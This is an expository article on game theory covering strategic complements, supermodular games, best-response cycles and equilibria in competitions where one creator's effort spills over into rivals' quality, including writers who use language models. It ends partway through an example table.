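# Strategic complementarities and best-response cycles in competition with quality spillovers

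## Effort, quality, spillovers and best responses

A competition has quality spillovers when one competitor's work also improves a rival's product. Suppose two writers compete for the same readers. The first does original reporting, and the second writes with a language model that looks up published articles. When the first writer's reporting improves, the second writer's articles can improve too, and she pays nothing for the improvement. Firms that do research are often in the same position, since imitating a rival's invention can cost less than developing it independently.

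Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It can be used to determine whether such a competition has a stable outcome, meaning a set of efforts that no competitor wants to change alone. In some cases it does, and the competitors even spur each other on. In others, the first writer works hard, the second uses that work to overtake her, and the first gives up. The second then has too little to build on and gives up as well, and the cycle begins again. Which case occurs depends largely on the rule that divides the readers. The main tools for telling these cases apart come from the theory of supermodular games, which Donald Topkis developed in the late 1970s and Xavier Vives, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and others brought into economics. *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) surveys the research that followed.

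### The notation

Player $i$ chooses an effort $x_i$ between 0, which means no work at all, and 1, which means as much as she can do. A profile $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ lists the efforts of all $N$ players. Player $i$'s effort costs her $c_i(x_i)$, an amount that depends on her own effort alone. Her quality $Q_i(x)$ may depend on everyone's effort, and this is where spillovers enter. A reward rule $M_i(Q)$ then turns the whole list of qualities into player $i$'s share of the audience, market or prize. Her payoff is the share minus the cost:

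$$U_i(x) = M_i(Q_1(x), \dots, Q_N(x)) - c_i(x_i).$$

Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Content Creation with Spillovers*, wrote the model in this form for creators whose work others reuse through language models. Effort covers labour, time and whatever else goes into a piece. Its cost starts at zero, never falls as effort rises, and is convex, so each further bit of effort costs at least as much as the one before. They set the audience size to 1 and let the shares sum to less than 1, because a platform can fill some of its space with other material. Rewards depend on efforts only through qualities, because the platform observes the finished article but cannot observe the effort behind it.

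Two familiar reward rules are examples of $M_i$. Under winner-takes-all, the player with the highest quality gets the whole audience, and players who tie for first place split it evenly. Under the proportional rule, which economists call a Tullock contest, player $i$ gets $Q_i$ divided by the sum of all qualities. With either rule, a player's effort can affect her payoff in three ways: through her own quality, her cost, and her rivals' quality. The last effect is unusual because her effort may hurt her, as when a writer improves a rival's articles and loses readers as a result.

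Models of research spillovers had this structure decades earlier. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms, where firm $i$ does research $x_i$ and has a unit production cost of $A - x_i - \beta x_j$. The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the rival's research spills over to firm $i$. The two models match if cost reduction takes the place of quality and profit takes the place of audience share, since each firm pays for its own research and both firms' research affects each firm's unit cost. They differ in that these firms choose how much to produce after doing their research, so their rewards come from competition in the product market rather than from an announced formula.

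### Best responses, equilibria and cycles

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff given the others' actions, and there may be more than one. In a pure equilibrium, every player chooses an action without randomising, and each action is a best response to the others. In a mixed equilibrium, at least one player randomises over her actions with fixed probabilities, and no player could raise her average payoff by changing what she does.

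The game of matching pennies has a mixed equilibrium but no pure one. Two players, Even and Odd, each lay down a penny. Even wins Odd's penny if the coins match and loses his own if they differ. Suppose both coins show heads. Odd's best response is to switch to tails. Even then does best to switch to tails too, Odd responds by returning to heads, and Even follows her. These four moves pass through all four possible positions and return the coins to where they started. There is no pure equilibrium because in every position one player wants to turn a coin. If each player shows heads at random half the time, the other wins half the time whichever side they choose, so neither can improve on an average payoff of zero.

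The loop is a best-response cycle, a sequence of best-response moves that returns to its starting profile without settling. It is also the smallest possible. A player has no reason to change an action that is already best unless another player has moved, so a cycle needs at least two players. Each must leave an action and return to it, which takes at least four moves in total.

When two players with finitely many actions and no ties take turns playing best responses, they end up in either a pure equilibrium or a cycle. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, illustrate this by drawing an arrow from every action to the opponent's best response to it. Exactly one arrow leaves each action, so a path along the arrows eventually returns to an action already visited and repeats from there. If the repeating part consists of just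 two actions, each is the best response to the other and the players have reached a pure equilibrium. If it is longer, they are in a cycle.

A best-response cycle does not prove that a game lacks a pure equilibrium, because the same game can contain both. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2017) gives an example with four actions per player. From the same starting position, play enters a four-step loop if the row player moves first, but reaches a pure equilibrium in one step if the column player does.

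Pangallo and his co-authors also found that among random two-player games with ten actions per player and strongly opposed payoffs (a correlation of −0.7), only 2.7% had no cycles. Two players with identical payoffs can never cycle, because each switch to a better action raises the payoff they share. Writers who compete for readers while improving each other's articles have partly opposed and partly shared interests. Their games are not random, though, and may have some structure that rules cycles out.

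### Strategic complements and substitutes

The analysis depends mostly on how one player's action changes another's incentives. Two players' actions are strategic complements if a higher action by one makes a higher action more worthwhile for the other, and strategic substitutes if it makes a higher action less worthwhile.

Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer introduced the terms "strategic complements" and "strategic substitutes" in a 1985 article. They studied firms that sell in more than one market, where a firm's decision in the first market changes its costs in the second and, through them, its competitors' behaviour there. In the working-paper version, *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983), the test is whether more aggressive play by one firm, meaning a lower price or a higher quantity, raises or lowers its competitors' *marginal* profitability, the profit they gain from playing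 a little more aggressively themselves. A price cut usually reduces a rival's total profit in either case, but the test is whether it gives the rival more or less reason to cut its own price. Firms that compete on price can face complements or substitutes, and so can firms that compete on quantity.

Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, brought strategic complementarity into macroeconomics and distinguished it from spillovers. They use "spillover" for an effect of one player's action on another's payoff, and "strategic complementarity" for an effect on what the other player wants to do. Quality spillovers in the writers' competition are not quite the same as their spillovers, because a rival's effort can raise a writer's quality and still reduce her payoff if the rival's own quality rises by more and readers switch to the rival.

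### Better quality, more productive effort, better-paid effort

Suppose a writer's rival starts to work harder. This may make the writer's articles better, which is a quality spillover. Her next hour of work may also improve her articles by more than it would have before, which is effort complementarity. And her next hour may earn her more than it would have before, which is strategic complementarity. Each of these claims can hold while the next one fails, although it is easy to infer one from another.

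The formula

$$Q_i = x_i + \beta x_j, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1,$$

which is the cost reduction in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's duopoly, has a quality spillover and no effort complementarity. The rival's effort adds $\beta x_j$ to player $i$'s quality. But a further unit of her own effort adds exactly one unit of quality, whether the rival is working flat out or asleep.

Let player $i$'s share be a quarter of her quality and her cost be $x_i^2/4$. Her payoff is $(x_i + \beta x_j)/4 - x_i^2/4$, which is highest at $x_i = 0.5$ for every value of $x_j$. With $\beta = 0.5$, a rival who goes from no effort to full effort raises her payoff by 0.125 but does not change her effort, because the spillover does not depend on what she does.

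Ohayon and colleagues assume effort complementarity throughout, and they offer two models of production in support. In the simpler one,

$$Q_i = x_i\Big(q_i + \sum_{j \neq i} q_{ij} x_j\Big),$$

where $q_i$ stands for what a creator achieves per unit of effort on her own and $q_{ij} \geq 0$ for how much creator $j$'s work helps her. A unit of her effort adds the whole bracket to her quality, and the bracket grows as the others work harder. The other model treats creators' efforts as additions to the stock of text that a language model can draw on. More text makes the model better, and a better model makes each hour spent with it more productive. For the rate of improvement they borrow a formula that researchers fitted to the training of language models, since studies of models that look up text have not settled on one. This makes the assumption plausible for writers who lean on such tools.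 It is some way from a measurement of what those writers gain.

Effort complementarity does not guarantee strategic complementarity. Suppose $Q_i = x_i(1 + x_j)/2$, and a platform gives each of two writers a share of the audience equal to her quality, capped at one half. If the rival is idle, raising effort from 0.5 to 1 lifts a writer's quality from 0.25 to 0.5, and her share rises equally. If the rival works at full effort, the same step lifts her quality from 0.5 to 1, twice the gain, but her share stays at one half, so the extra effort earns her less than when the rival is idle.

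Cooper and John found a milder version of this among people who put effort into a shared product. When one partner works harder, everyone else's effort becomes more productive, but everyone also has more to consume, and people who have more tend to value an addition less. The others work harder in response only if the gain in productivity outweighs this fall in value.

A rival's effort can also raise the reward for a player's own effort without making that effort more productive. Suppose the reward is proportional to the *square* of quality in the earlier example, $Q_i = x_i + \beta x_j$ with $\beta = 0.5$. Going from no effort to full effort adds 1 to quality whatever the rival does. But it raises squared quality from 0 to 1 if the rival is idle, and from 0.25 to 2.25 if the rival is at full effort, so the reward for the same work doubles.

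Of the three properties, strategic complementarity determines equilibrium behaviour. A player chooses her effort by comparing what a little more would earn with what it would cost. Her cost does not depend on her rival's actions, so a rival can influence her choice only by changing what the extra effort earns. With smooth payoffs, the influence is positive if the cross-partial derivative of her payoff with respect to her own and her rival's effort is positive. Facts about production alone cannot determine this sign, because the payoff also depends on how the reward rule treats quality.

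### The two-creator example

One numerical case will serve for most of what follows. It takes the functional form of a pair of creators that Ohayon and colleagues constructed for a proof, with numbers filled in:

$$Q_1 = 0.4 + 0.05x_1, \qquad Q_2 = 0.4 + 0.1x_2(1 + x_1).$$

Creators 1 and 2 choose efforts $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, at costs $0.02x_1$ and $0.07x_2$, and compete for an audience of size 1. Both have a quality of 0.4 before they do any work, which can be thought of as the value of their older articles. Creator 1 is the reporter. Her effort improves her own work a little and also improves creator 2's, but creator 2's effort doesn't affect creator 1's work. The four corner profiles, where each creator chooses an effort of either 0 or 1, are the most interesting.

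| Efforts $(x_1, x_2)$ | Quality of creator 1 | Quality of creator 2 | Cost to creator 1 | Cost to creator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.07 |
| (1, 1) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Creator 2's full effort adds 0.1 to her quality when creator 1 is idle and 0.2 when creator 1 is working, so the two creators' efforts are complements in production. Creator 1's effort does not raise creator 2's quality when creator 2 is idle. The table omits payoffs because they depend heavily on the reward rule. For example, if the platform divides the audience in proportion to quality, the creators' best responses cycle through the four combinations of zero and full effort.

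## Testing for strategic complementarity with cross-partial derivatives

With smooth payoffs, testing for strategic complementarity is a short calculation. Write down player $i$'s payoff $U_i$ as a function of everyone's actions. Differentiate it with respect to her own action $x_i$, which gives what a little more effort earns her, net of its cost. Differentiate the result with respect to a rival's action $x_j$. Then check the sign of

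$$U_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 U_i}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

at every profile the players could choose, for every player and every rival. If it is never negative, the actions are strategic complements. If it is never positive, they are strategic substitutes. If it changes sign, they are neither.

Her own cost $c_i(x_i)$ drops out at the second differentiation, so an analyst can run the test without knowing what effort costs anyone.

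Price competition is the standard example. Two firms sell competing products that cost nothing to make, and firm $i$ sells $12 - 2p_i + p_j$ units when it charges $p_i$ and its rival charges $p_j$. With prices between 0 and 6, sales are never negative. Firm $i$'s profit is

$$U_i = p_i(12 - 2p_i + p_j).$$

Differentiating firm $i$'s profit with respect to $p_i$ gives $12 - 4p_i + p_j$, and differentiating that with respect to $p_j$ gives 1, which is positive everywhere. Setting the first derivative to zero gives the best response, $p_i = 3 + p_j/4$. A firm should charge 3.5 if its rival charges 2, and 4.5 if its rival charges 6. When the rival charges more, the firm has more customers, so it gains more from raising its margin.

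The order of differentiation does not matter, and differentiating first with respect to the rival's action is sometimes quicker. Muhamet Yildiz does this for linear demand in his lecture slides, *Supermodularity*. If a one-unit increase in the rival's price brings a firm $b$ extra customers, it adds $b(p_i - c_i)$ to the firm's profit, where $c_i$ is the unit cost, and this amount grows with the firm's own price $p_i$.

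### The slope of the best response

The cross-partial also helps to determine how strongly a player reacts. At a best response $b(x_j)$ strictly between the lowest and highest possible actions, the marginal payoff is zero: $U_i'(b(x_j), x_j) = 0$, where the prime means the derivative by her own action. This remains true as $x_j$ changes, so differentiating the whole equation by $x_j$ gives $U_{ii}\,b'(x_j) + U_{ij} = 0$, or

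$$b'(x_j) = -\frac{U_{ij}}{U_{ii}}.$$

Here $U_{ii}$ is the second derivative of her payoff with respect to her own action. If the payoff is strictly concave, with $U_{ii}$ negative, the slope has the same sign as the cross-partial. In the price example, the slope is $-1/(-4) = 1/4$, which matches the best-response formula above.

The derivation requires a smooth payoff, strict concavity and an interior optimum. Effort games often fail one of these conditions. A cost proportional to effort can push the best response to zero or full effort, and a prize can make the payoff discontinuous.

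### Increasing differences

A comparison of four payoffs covers these cases too. Player $i$'s payoff has increasing differences if, for any two of her own actions $x_i'' > x_i'$ and any two rival actions $x_j'' > x_j'$,

$$U_i(x_i'', x_j'') - U_i(x_i', x_j'') \;\geq\; U_i(x_i'', x_j') - U_i(x_i', x_j').$$

Each side is what she gains by stepping up from the lower action to the higher one, and the inequality requires this gain to be at least as large against the higher rival action. The cross-partial condition implies it, because the left side minus the right side equals

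$$\int_{x_i'}^{x_i''}\!\int_{x_j'}^{x_j''} U_{ij}(s,t)\,dt\,ds,$$

and the integral of a function that is never negative cannot be negative. In the price example, a firm that raises its price from 3 to 4 gains nothing if its rival charges 2, since it earns 24 either way. If the rival charges 6, its profit rises from 36 to 40. The gain grows by 4, which is the cross-partial of 1 times the area of a rectangle with sides 1 and 4.

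With smooth payoffs, the converse also holds. If the cross-partial is negative at one point, it is negative on some small rectangle around that point, so increasing differences fails there. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, call this equivalence Topkis's characterization theorem.

If players choose from a finite list of actions, the analyst only needs to compare neighbouring cells of the payoff table, since any larger rectangle is a sum of small ones. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) defines complementarity this way for two players, in a strict version where the gain must grow. If a player and a rival each have ten actions, the player's test takes 81 comparisons. With more than one rival, the analyst can check each separately, because a joint increase in the rivals' actions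 can be split into one increase at a time and the changes added.

### Why best responses then increase

Donald Topkis's monotonicity theorem turns this property of payoffs into a prediction about behaviour. Let $a$ be a best response to the low rival action $x_j'$, and let $b$ be a best response to the high one, $x_j''$. Suppose that the player responds to the higher action by doing less, so that $a > b$. Then

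$$0 \leq U_i(a, x_j') - U_i(b, x_j') \leq U_i(a, x_j'') - U_i(b, x_j'') \leq 0.$$

The first inequality holds because $a$ is a best response to $x_j'$, the second follows from increasing differences, and the third holds because $b$ is a best response to $x_j''$. The chain starts and ends at zero, so every inequality in it holds with equality. Therefore $a$ is also a best response to the high action $x_j''$, and $b$ is also a best response to the low action $x_j'$.

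If best responses are unique, this is a contradiction, so the best response cannot fall. If there are several, a choice can fall, but only between equally good actions. The largest best response never falls, because otherwise $a$ would be a best response to $x_j''$ that exceeds the largest one. By the symmetric argument, the smallest never falls either. When the gain from stepping up strictly grows, the middle inequality is strict, so $a > b$ is impossible and every best response to the higher action is at least as high as every best response to the lower one.

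The proof uses no derivatives and no concavity. It assumes only that best responses exist, which continuous payoffs on a closed interval guarantee. Suppose two writers have quality $Q_i = x_i(1 + x_j)/2$, the platform gives each a share equal to half her quality, and effort costs $0.375x_i$. The payoff is

$$U_i = x_i\left(\frac{1 + x_j}{4} - 0.375\right).$$

Since this is linear in $x_i$, $U_{ii}$ is zero and the slope formula would divide by zero. The theorem still applies because the cross-partial is 1/4. The best response jumps upwards, from no effort when the rival's effort is below 0.5 to full effort when it is above. At exactly 0.5, every effort is a best response.

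Increasing best responses are also what guarantees an equilibrium, through a fixed-point argument.

### Strategies with several parts

Firms often choose a price and an advertising budget together, and writers choose how much to research and how much to promote. Such strategies must meet a second condition, which is that increasing one part of a player's strategy must not reduce the marginal return to another part. In Milgrom and Roberts's smooth version, the cross-partial between any two parts of a player's own strategy must never be negative, nor may the cross-partial between any part of her strategy and any part of a rival's. With two firms that each choose price and advertising, this means checking five cross-partials per firm. When each player chooses only one action, the own-strategy condition holds automatically, and Amir (2005), in *Supermodularity and Complementarity in Economics*,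 presents the theory for that case without lattice theory.

Suppose each firm in the price example also chooses advertising $a_i$, which brings in one customer per unit and costs $a_i^2$. Its profit is then $p_i(12 - 2p_i + p_j + a_i) - a_i^2$. Price and advertising reinforce each other, with a cross-partial of 1, because an extra customer is worth more at a higher price. The firm maximizes profit by setting $p_i = (12 + p_j)/3.5$ and $a_i = p_i/2$. If the rival raises its price from 2 to 5.5, the firm raises its own price from 4 to 5 and its advertising from 2 to 2.5. With advertising fixed at 2, it would raise its price only to 4.875. The game would fail the test if advertising also took customers from the other firm, because the cross-partial between a firm's price and its rival's advertising would then be negative.

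Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, separate two effects. A change outside the player's control affects each part of her strategy directly, and the parts then affect one another. If the parts work against each other, the second effect can outweigh the first. For example, suppose a writer spends effort $y$ on reporting and $z$ on promotion, at a cost of $(y^2 + z^2 + yz)/2$. The last term means that each activity makes the other more tiring. When her rival is idle, a unit of either earns her 0.90, and she does best with 0.6 of each. When the rival works hard, reporting earns 0.96 per unit and promotion earns 1.20. Both now earn more, but her best choice is 0.48 of reporting and 0.96 of promotion, because the extra promotion makes reporting more tiring.

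### Logarithms

Many payoff functions fail the cross-partial test even though their best responses increase in rivals' actions. A player's choice depends only on how her payoffs rank her actions, while the cross-partial also depends on the size of those payoffs. Any transformation that preserves the ranking does not change best responses, so the analyst can transform the payoff before testing it.

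Taking logarithms helps when a positive payoff is a product, because it turns the product into a sum. A firm's profit is its margin times its sales. The logarithm of the margin depends only on the firm's own price, so only the logarithm of sales matters for the cross-partial. Milgrom and Roberts show that the condition then holds exactly when a rival's price rise does not make the firm's customers more sensitive, in percentage terms, to the firm's own price. Linear demand satisfies this, as do several other common forms.

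One of these is logit demand, in which firm $i$'s share of the customers is

$$s_i = \frac{e^{-p_i}}{e^{-p_i} + e^{-p_j}}.$$

With no production costs, profit is $p_i s_i$, and its cross-partial is $s_i s_j[1 - p_i(1 - 2s_i)]$. If the firm charges 4 and its rival charges 2, the firm has about 12% of the customers and the cross-partial is about −0.21, so the test fails when applied to profit itself. The cross-partial of the logarithm of profit is $s_i s_j$, which is positive at all prices, so the firm's best response always increases with its rival's price.

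Taking logarithms also helps with bids in an auction, where the expected payoff is the value of winning times the probability of winning. Yildiz uses this step to find when a bidder with a higher type bids more, whatever the probabilities are. It is much less useful when the payoff is a share of an audience minus a cost of effort, because the logarithm of a difference does not split into separate terms and is undefined where the payoff is negative.

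### Single crossing

The proof of Topkis's theorem needs less than increasing differences. It is enough that a step up which pays against a low rival action still pays against a high one, even if it pays less. Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, built their theory on this single-crossing condition. For $x_i'' > x_i'$ and $x_j'' > x_j'$, it requires

$$U_i(x_i'', x_j') - U_i(x_i', x_j') \geq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; U_i(x_i'', x_j'') - U_i(x_i', x_j'') \geq 0,$$

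and the same with both inequalities strict. As the rival's action rises, the gain from stepping up may go from negative to positive but never back. For strategies with several parts, Milgrom and Shannon weaken the own-strategy condition in a similar way, to one called quasi-supermodularity.

Single crossing is useful when the analyst can determine the sign of the gain from a step but not how its size changes. Vives and Vravosinos note that it has no equivalent in terms of cross-partials, so one generally has to compare pairs of actions. A more serious drawback is that the sum of functions with the single crossing property need not have it. Quah and Strulovici address this problem in *Aggregating the single crossing property* by finding exactly when the sum does have it.

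Subtracting a cost from a payoff can destroy single crossing. Suppose a step up in effort adds 0.3 to a writer's share of the audience when her rival is idle and 0.1 when her rival works. Her share satisfies single crossing because the gain is positive in both cases. But if the step costs 0.2, her net gain is 0.1 against an idle rival and −0.1 against a working one, so she takes the step only when her rival is idle. In a competition where players earn a share and bear a cost of effort, the test for single crossing must therefore use the whole payoff and be repeated whenever the cost changes. Increasing differences holds for any such cost if it holds for the share, because the same cost is subtracted from both sides of the inequality.

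Quasi-supermodularity is also fragile. Amir and Rietzke point out that adding an increasing function of just one part of the strategy can destroy it. They found a way to avoid this problem when comparing two situations, such as a polluting monopolist who faces an emissions tax under one policy and receives a research subsidy under another. The firm's best output and research are at least as high under the subsidy as under the tax if two conditions hold. First, the payoff with no policy is quasi-supermodular. Second, any increase in output and research that is profitable under the tax is also profitable without a policy, and any that is profitable without a policy is also profitable under the subsidy. The payoffs under the tax and the subsidy don't have to be quasi-supermodular themselves.

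### Interval dominance

Single crossing is a condition on every pair of actions, including pairs on opposite sides of the best one. In *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, Quah and Strulovici (2009) require the single-crossing implication only for pairs where, against the low rival action, the higher action does at least as well as the lower action and every action in between.

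Their example is a firm that builds a plant before it knows demand. The state of demand takes the place of the rival's action. The firm's product sells at a price of 1, and each unit of capacity costs 0.2. In the low state, customers want 10 units, which cost 0.1 each to make. In the high state, they want 12 units, which cost 0.7 each. The best capacity therefore rises from 10 to 12. In the low state, capacities of 8 and 15 earn profits of 5.6 and 6, so the larger plant is better. In the high state, they earn 0.8 and 0.6, so the smaller plant is better and single crossing fails. Interval dominance places no condition on this pair, because an intermediate capacity of 10 earns more than 15 in the low state.

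The weaker condition's guarantee holds only when the available choices form an interval. If the firm had to choose between plants of size 8 and 15, it would build the larger one when demand is low and the smaller one when demand is high.

Interval dominance also has a test that uses first derivatives. Find a positive function $\alpha$ that never falls as the action rises, such that

$$U_i'(x_i, x_j'') \geq \alpha(x_i)\,U_i'(x_i, x_j')$$

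at every action. If $\alpha$ can equal 1 throughout, the payoff has increasing differences, and if it can be some other constant, the payoff has single crossing. In the plant example, $\alpha$ can be 1/7 up to a capacity of 10 and 1 above it. The test is useful for payoffs with several peaks. Quah and Strulovici apply it to someone deciding when to end a project that makes money in some periods and loses it in others, and prove that a more patient person never stops earlier.

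They also give a version that suits effort games. It requires the full increasing-differences inequality, not just a condition on signs, for the pairs that interval dominance considers. If a player's reward satisfies this inequality, so does her reward minus any cost that never falls as effort rises.

### How the test goes wrong

The sign of the cross-partial at an equilibrium says nothing about the rest of the strategy space. Suppose a writer's payoff is

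$$U_i = x_i(0.16 + x_j - x_j^2) - \frac{x_i^2}{2}.$$

A writer gets useful material from a moderately active rival, but a very active one leaves her little to write about. Her best response is the expression in the first brackets, and both writers choose 0.4 in one equilibrium. The cross-partial, $1 - 2x_j$, is positive when the rival's effort is below 0.5 and negative when it is above 0.5. It is 0.2 at the equilibrium, so the writers' efforts look like complements there, but against a rival at full effort the writer cuts her effort to 0.16.

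When a payoff has a kink, strategic complementarity can fail even if the cross-partial is nonnegative everywhere it exists. The platform from the previous section, which caps each writer's share at one half, is an example. With quality $Q_i = x_i(1 + x_j)/2$, the cross-partial of the share is 1/2 below the cap and 0 above it. But the same extra effort can earn less against a working rival than against an idle one, as that section showed. The violation occurs at the cap, where the marginal return to effort jumps down to zero. The integral argument fails there because it requires the marginal payoff to change without jumps. Payoffs with caps, thresholds or prizes therefore need the four-payoff comparison.

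Measuring slopes at corners leads to a different mistake. In the two-creator example under the proportional rule, each creator's best response at the four corner profiles is strictly zero or full effort. When creator 1 goes from zero to full effort, creator 2's best response does too. But a small change in one creator's effort does not move the other's best response, so someone who measured slopes near those corners would wrongly conclude that the creators ignore each other. Increasing differences can still be used at a corner, where the slope formula does not apply, because it compares whole steps in effort.

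These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for increasing best responses, so failing them does not prove that best responses decrease. Suppose the two firms in the price example can charge more than 6, and sales are zero wherever the formula would be negative. If the rival charges 0, a firm sells nothing at a price of 7 or 8, so raising its price from 7 to 8 does not change its profit. If the rival charges 3, the firm earns 7 at a price of 7 and nothing at a price of 8, so the same increase lowers its profit by 7. Increasing differences, single crossing and interval dominance therefore all fail. The best response is still $3 + p_j/4$, because no firm wants to charge a price at which nobody buys. When a payoff fails every test, the analyst has to compute the best responses directly. Vives and Vravosinos describe a less artificial case, in which firms each sell several products under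 logit demand. Their profits are neither supermodular nor log-supermodular in their own prices, but their best responses still increase.

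## What increasing best responses guarantee

If no player's best response ever falls when the others raise their actions, the game has a pure equilibrium. A simple iteration finds the lowest and highest equilibria, and the analyst can often say which of them the players prefer. Each result has its own conditions. With three or more players, best responses can still cycle unless the equilibrium is unique.

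### Tarski's fixed-point theorem

A function $f$ from $[0, 1]$ to itself that never falls must have a fixed point, where $f(x) = x$. On a graph, the points where $f(x) = x$ lie on the diagonal from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. The graph of $f$ starts on or above this diagonal, since no value is below 0, and ends on or below it, since no value is above 1. The graph can jump only upwards, so it cannot jump from above the diagonal to below it and must meet the diagonal somewhere. A function that falls may have no fixed point. For example, a function that equals 1 up to 0.5 and 0 afterwards jumps over the diagonal without meeting it.

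If $f$ is the best-response function in a game between two identical players, a fixed point of $f$ is an action that is the best response to itself, so it is a pure equilibrium for both players to choose it.

*A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications* (Tarski, 1955) proved the result for any complete lattice, which is an ordered set where every collection of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Profiles of actions from closed intervals form a complete lattice if $x \geq y$ means that every player's action in $x$ is at least as high as in $y$. Some profiles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), are not comparable under this order, but the theorem still applies.

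Let $B(x)$ be the profile of best responses to $x$, and suppose for now that they are unique. Let $S$ be the set of profiles with $B(x) \geq x$, where nobody wants to do less. The lowest profile is in $S$, so $S$ is not empty. Let $s$ be the least upper bound of $S$. For every $x$ in $S$, we have $s \geq x$ and therefore $B(s) \geq B(x) \geq x$. So $B(s)$ is also an upper bound of $S$, which means $B(s) \geq s$. Applying $B$ to both sides gives $B(B(s)) \geq B(s)$, so $B(s)$ is in $S$ and cannot exceed $s$. Therefore $B(s) = s$, and $s$ is an equilibrium. It is the largest one, because $S$ contains every equilibrium.

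The proof does not require each payoff to be quasiconcave in the player's own action, as the usual existence theorem does. When that action is a single number, quasiconcavity rules out payoffs with separate peaks. *Nash equilibrium with strategic complementarities* (Vives, 1990) uses Tarski's theorem to prove existence without this condition.

For example, suppose two writers have quality $Q_i = x_i + 0.5x_j$, a platform gives each a share of $Q_i^2/5$, and effort costs $0.3x_i$. The payoff is convex in a writer's own effort, so her best choice is always 0 or 1. Full effort adds $(1 + x_j)/5$ to her share, which exceeds its cost of 0.3 when her rival's effort is above 0.5. Her best response jumps from 0 to 1 at that point, so the game has two pure equilibria, (0, 0) and (1, 1).

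### Finding the smallest and largest equilibria

In the price game from the previous section, a firm's best response to a rival's price $p_j$ is $3 + p_j/4$. Suppose that neither firm can charge more than 10, and that sales are zero wherever the demand formula would be negative. We can then start both prices at 0 and let each firm respond to the other's previous price, and do the same starting from 10.

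| Round | Starting from 0 | Starting from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 4.375 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 4.09 |
| 4 | 3.98 | 4.02 |

Prices that start at 0 can only rise, because the first response cannot be below 0 and each firm responds to a higher price with a higher price. Prices that start at 10 fall for the same reason. Both sequences approach 4, the only price that is a best response to itself.

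When players have several best responses, the analyst uses the smallest ones in the rising sequence and the largest ones in the falling sequence. The falling sequence starts at or above every equilibrium, and increasing best responses preserve that order at each step, so no equilibrium can lie above its limit. By the same reasoning, none can lie below the limit of the rising sequence. A supermodular game is one where the actions are strategic complements and the parts of each player's own strategy reinforce one another. Topkis showed in 1979 that such a game has a smallest and a largest equilibrium, and gave a method for computing them.

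This iteration also needs continuity. Olszewski (2021), in *On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices*, points out that Tarski's theorem holds without continuity, but an ordinary infinite sequence may then be too short to reach a fixed point. It can converge to a profile where players still want to move, and the analyst has to resume iterating from there.

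If the players are interchangeable, the smallest and largest equilibria are symmetric, as Vives and Vravosinos note. We can then find them by solving $x = b(x)$, where $b(x)$ is a player's best response when everyone else chooses $x$. If this equation has only one solution, the game has no other equilibrium, not even an asymmetric one.

Vives and Zhou (1994), in *The set of Nash equilibria of a supermodular game*, showed that the equilibria themselves form a complete lattice, so for any two equilibria there is a smallest equilibrium above both and a largest equilibrium below both. *Existence and structure of Nash equilibria for supermodular games* (2024) later corrected some problems in Zhou's proof.

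These are not always the profiles one gets by taking each player's higher or lower action. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (Neary, 2026) gives an example with six players on a network, each choosing a low or a high action. A hub is linked to a friend and to the inner member of each of two pairs, A and B. Each inner member is also linked to the outer member of her pair, who has no other links. A player wants to choose high if more than 60% of her neighbours do. The hub therefore needs at least two of her three neighbours to be high, an inner member needs both of hers, and the friend and the outer members copy their only neighbour.

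This game has four equilibria. Everyone can be low, everyone can be high, or the hub and her friend can be high together with either pair. If each player takes the lower of her actions in the last two equilibria, only the hub and her friend remain high. This is not an equilibrium, because only one of the hub's three neighbours is high, so she switches to low and her friend follows. The largest equilibrium below both is therefore the one where everyone is low.

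### Bounds on reasoning and learning

An equilibrium assumes that players correctly anticipate one another's choices. Milgrom and Roberts showed that in a supermodular game, the smallest and largest equilibria also bound what players might do when they know much less.

One action strictly dominates another if it earns more whatever the rivals do. A rational player never chooses a dominated action. If she knows that her rivals are rational too, she can ignore their dominated actions, which may make more of her own actions dominated, and so on. Milgrom and Roberts proved that the lowest and highest actions that survive this process are the ones played in the smallest and largest equilibria. These bounds also contain all mixed equilibria and all rationalizable actions, meaning those a player could justify by some belief about rivals who reason in the same way.

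Each round of elimination corresponds to one step of the best-response iteration. Suppose nobody goes above the profile $\bar{x}$, and let $\bar{b}$ be player $i$'s largest best response to it. Any action $z$ above $\bar{b}$ earns less than $\bar{b}$ against $\bar{x}$. By increasing differences, the step up from $\bar{b}$ to $z$ is worth no more against lower rival actions, so $\bar{b}$ strictly dominates $z$. In the price game, the first round leaves prices from 3 to 5.5, the second leaves 3.75 to 4.375, and only a price of 4 survives them all. (Increasing differences fails for some prices above 6, but 5.5 still beats every higher price, and the remaining prices are in the range where the condition holds.)

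Increasing best responses alone are not enough for this result. Suppose a player's payoffs are as follows.

| Player's action | Rival plays 0 | Rival plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

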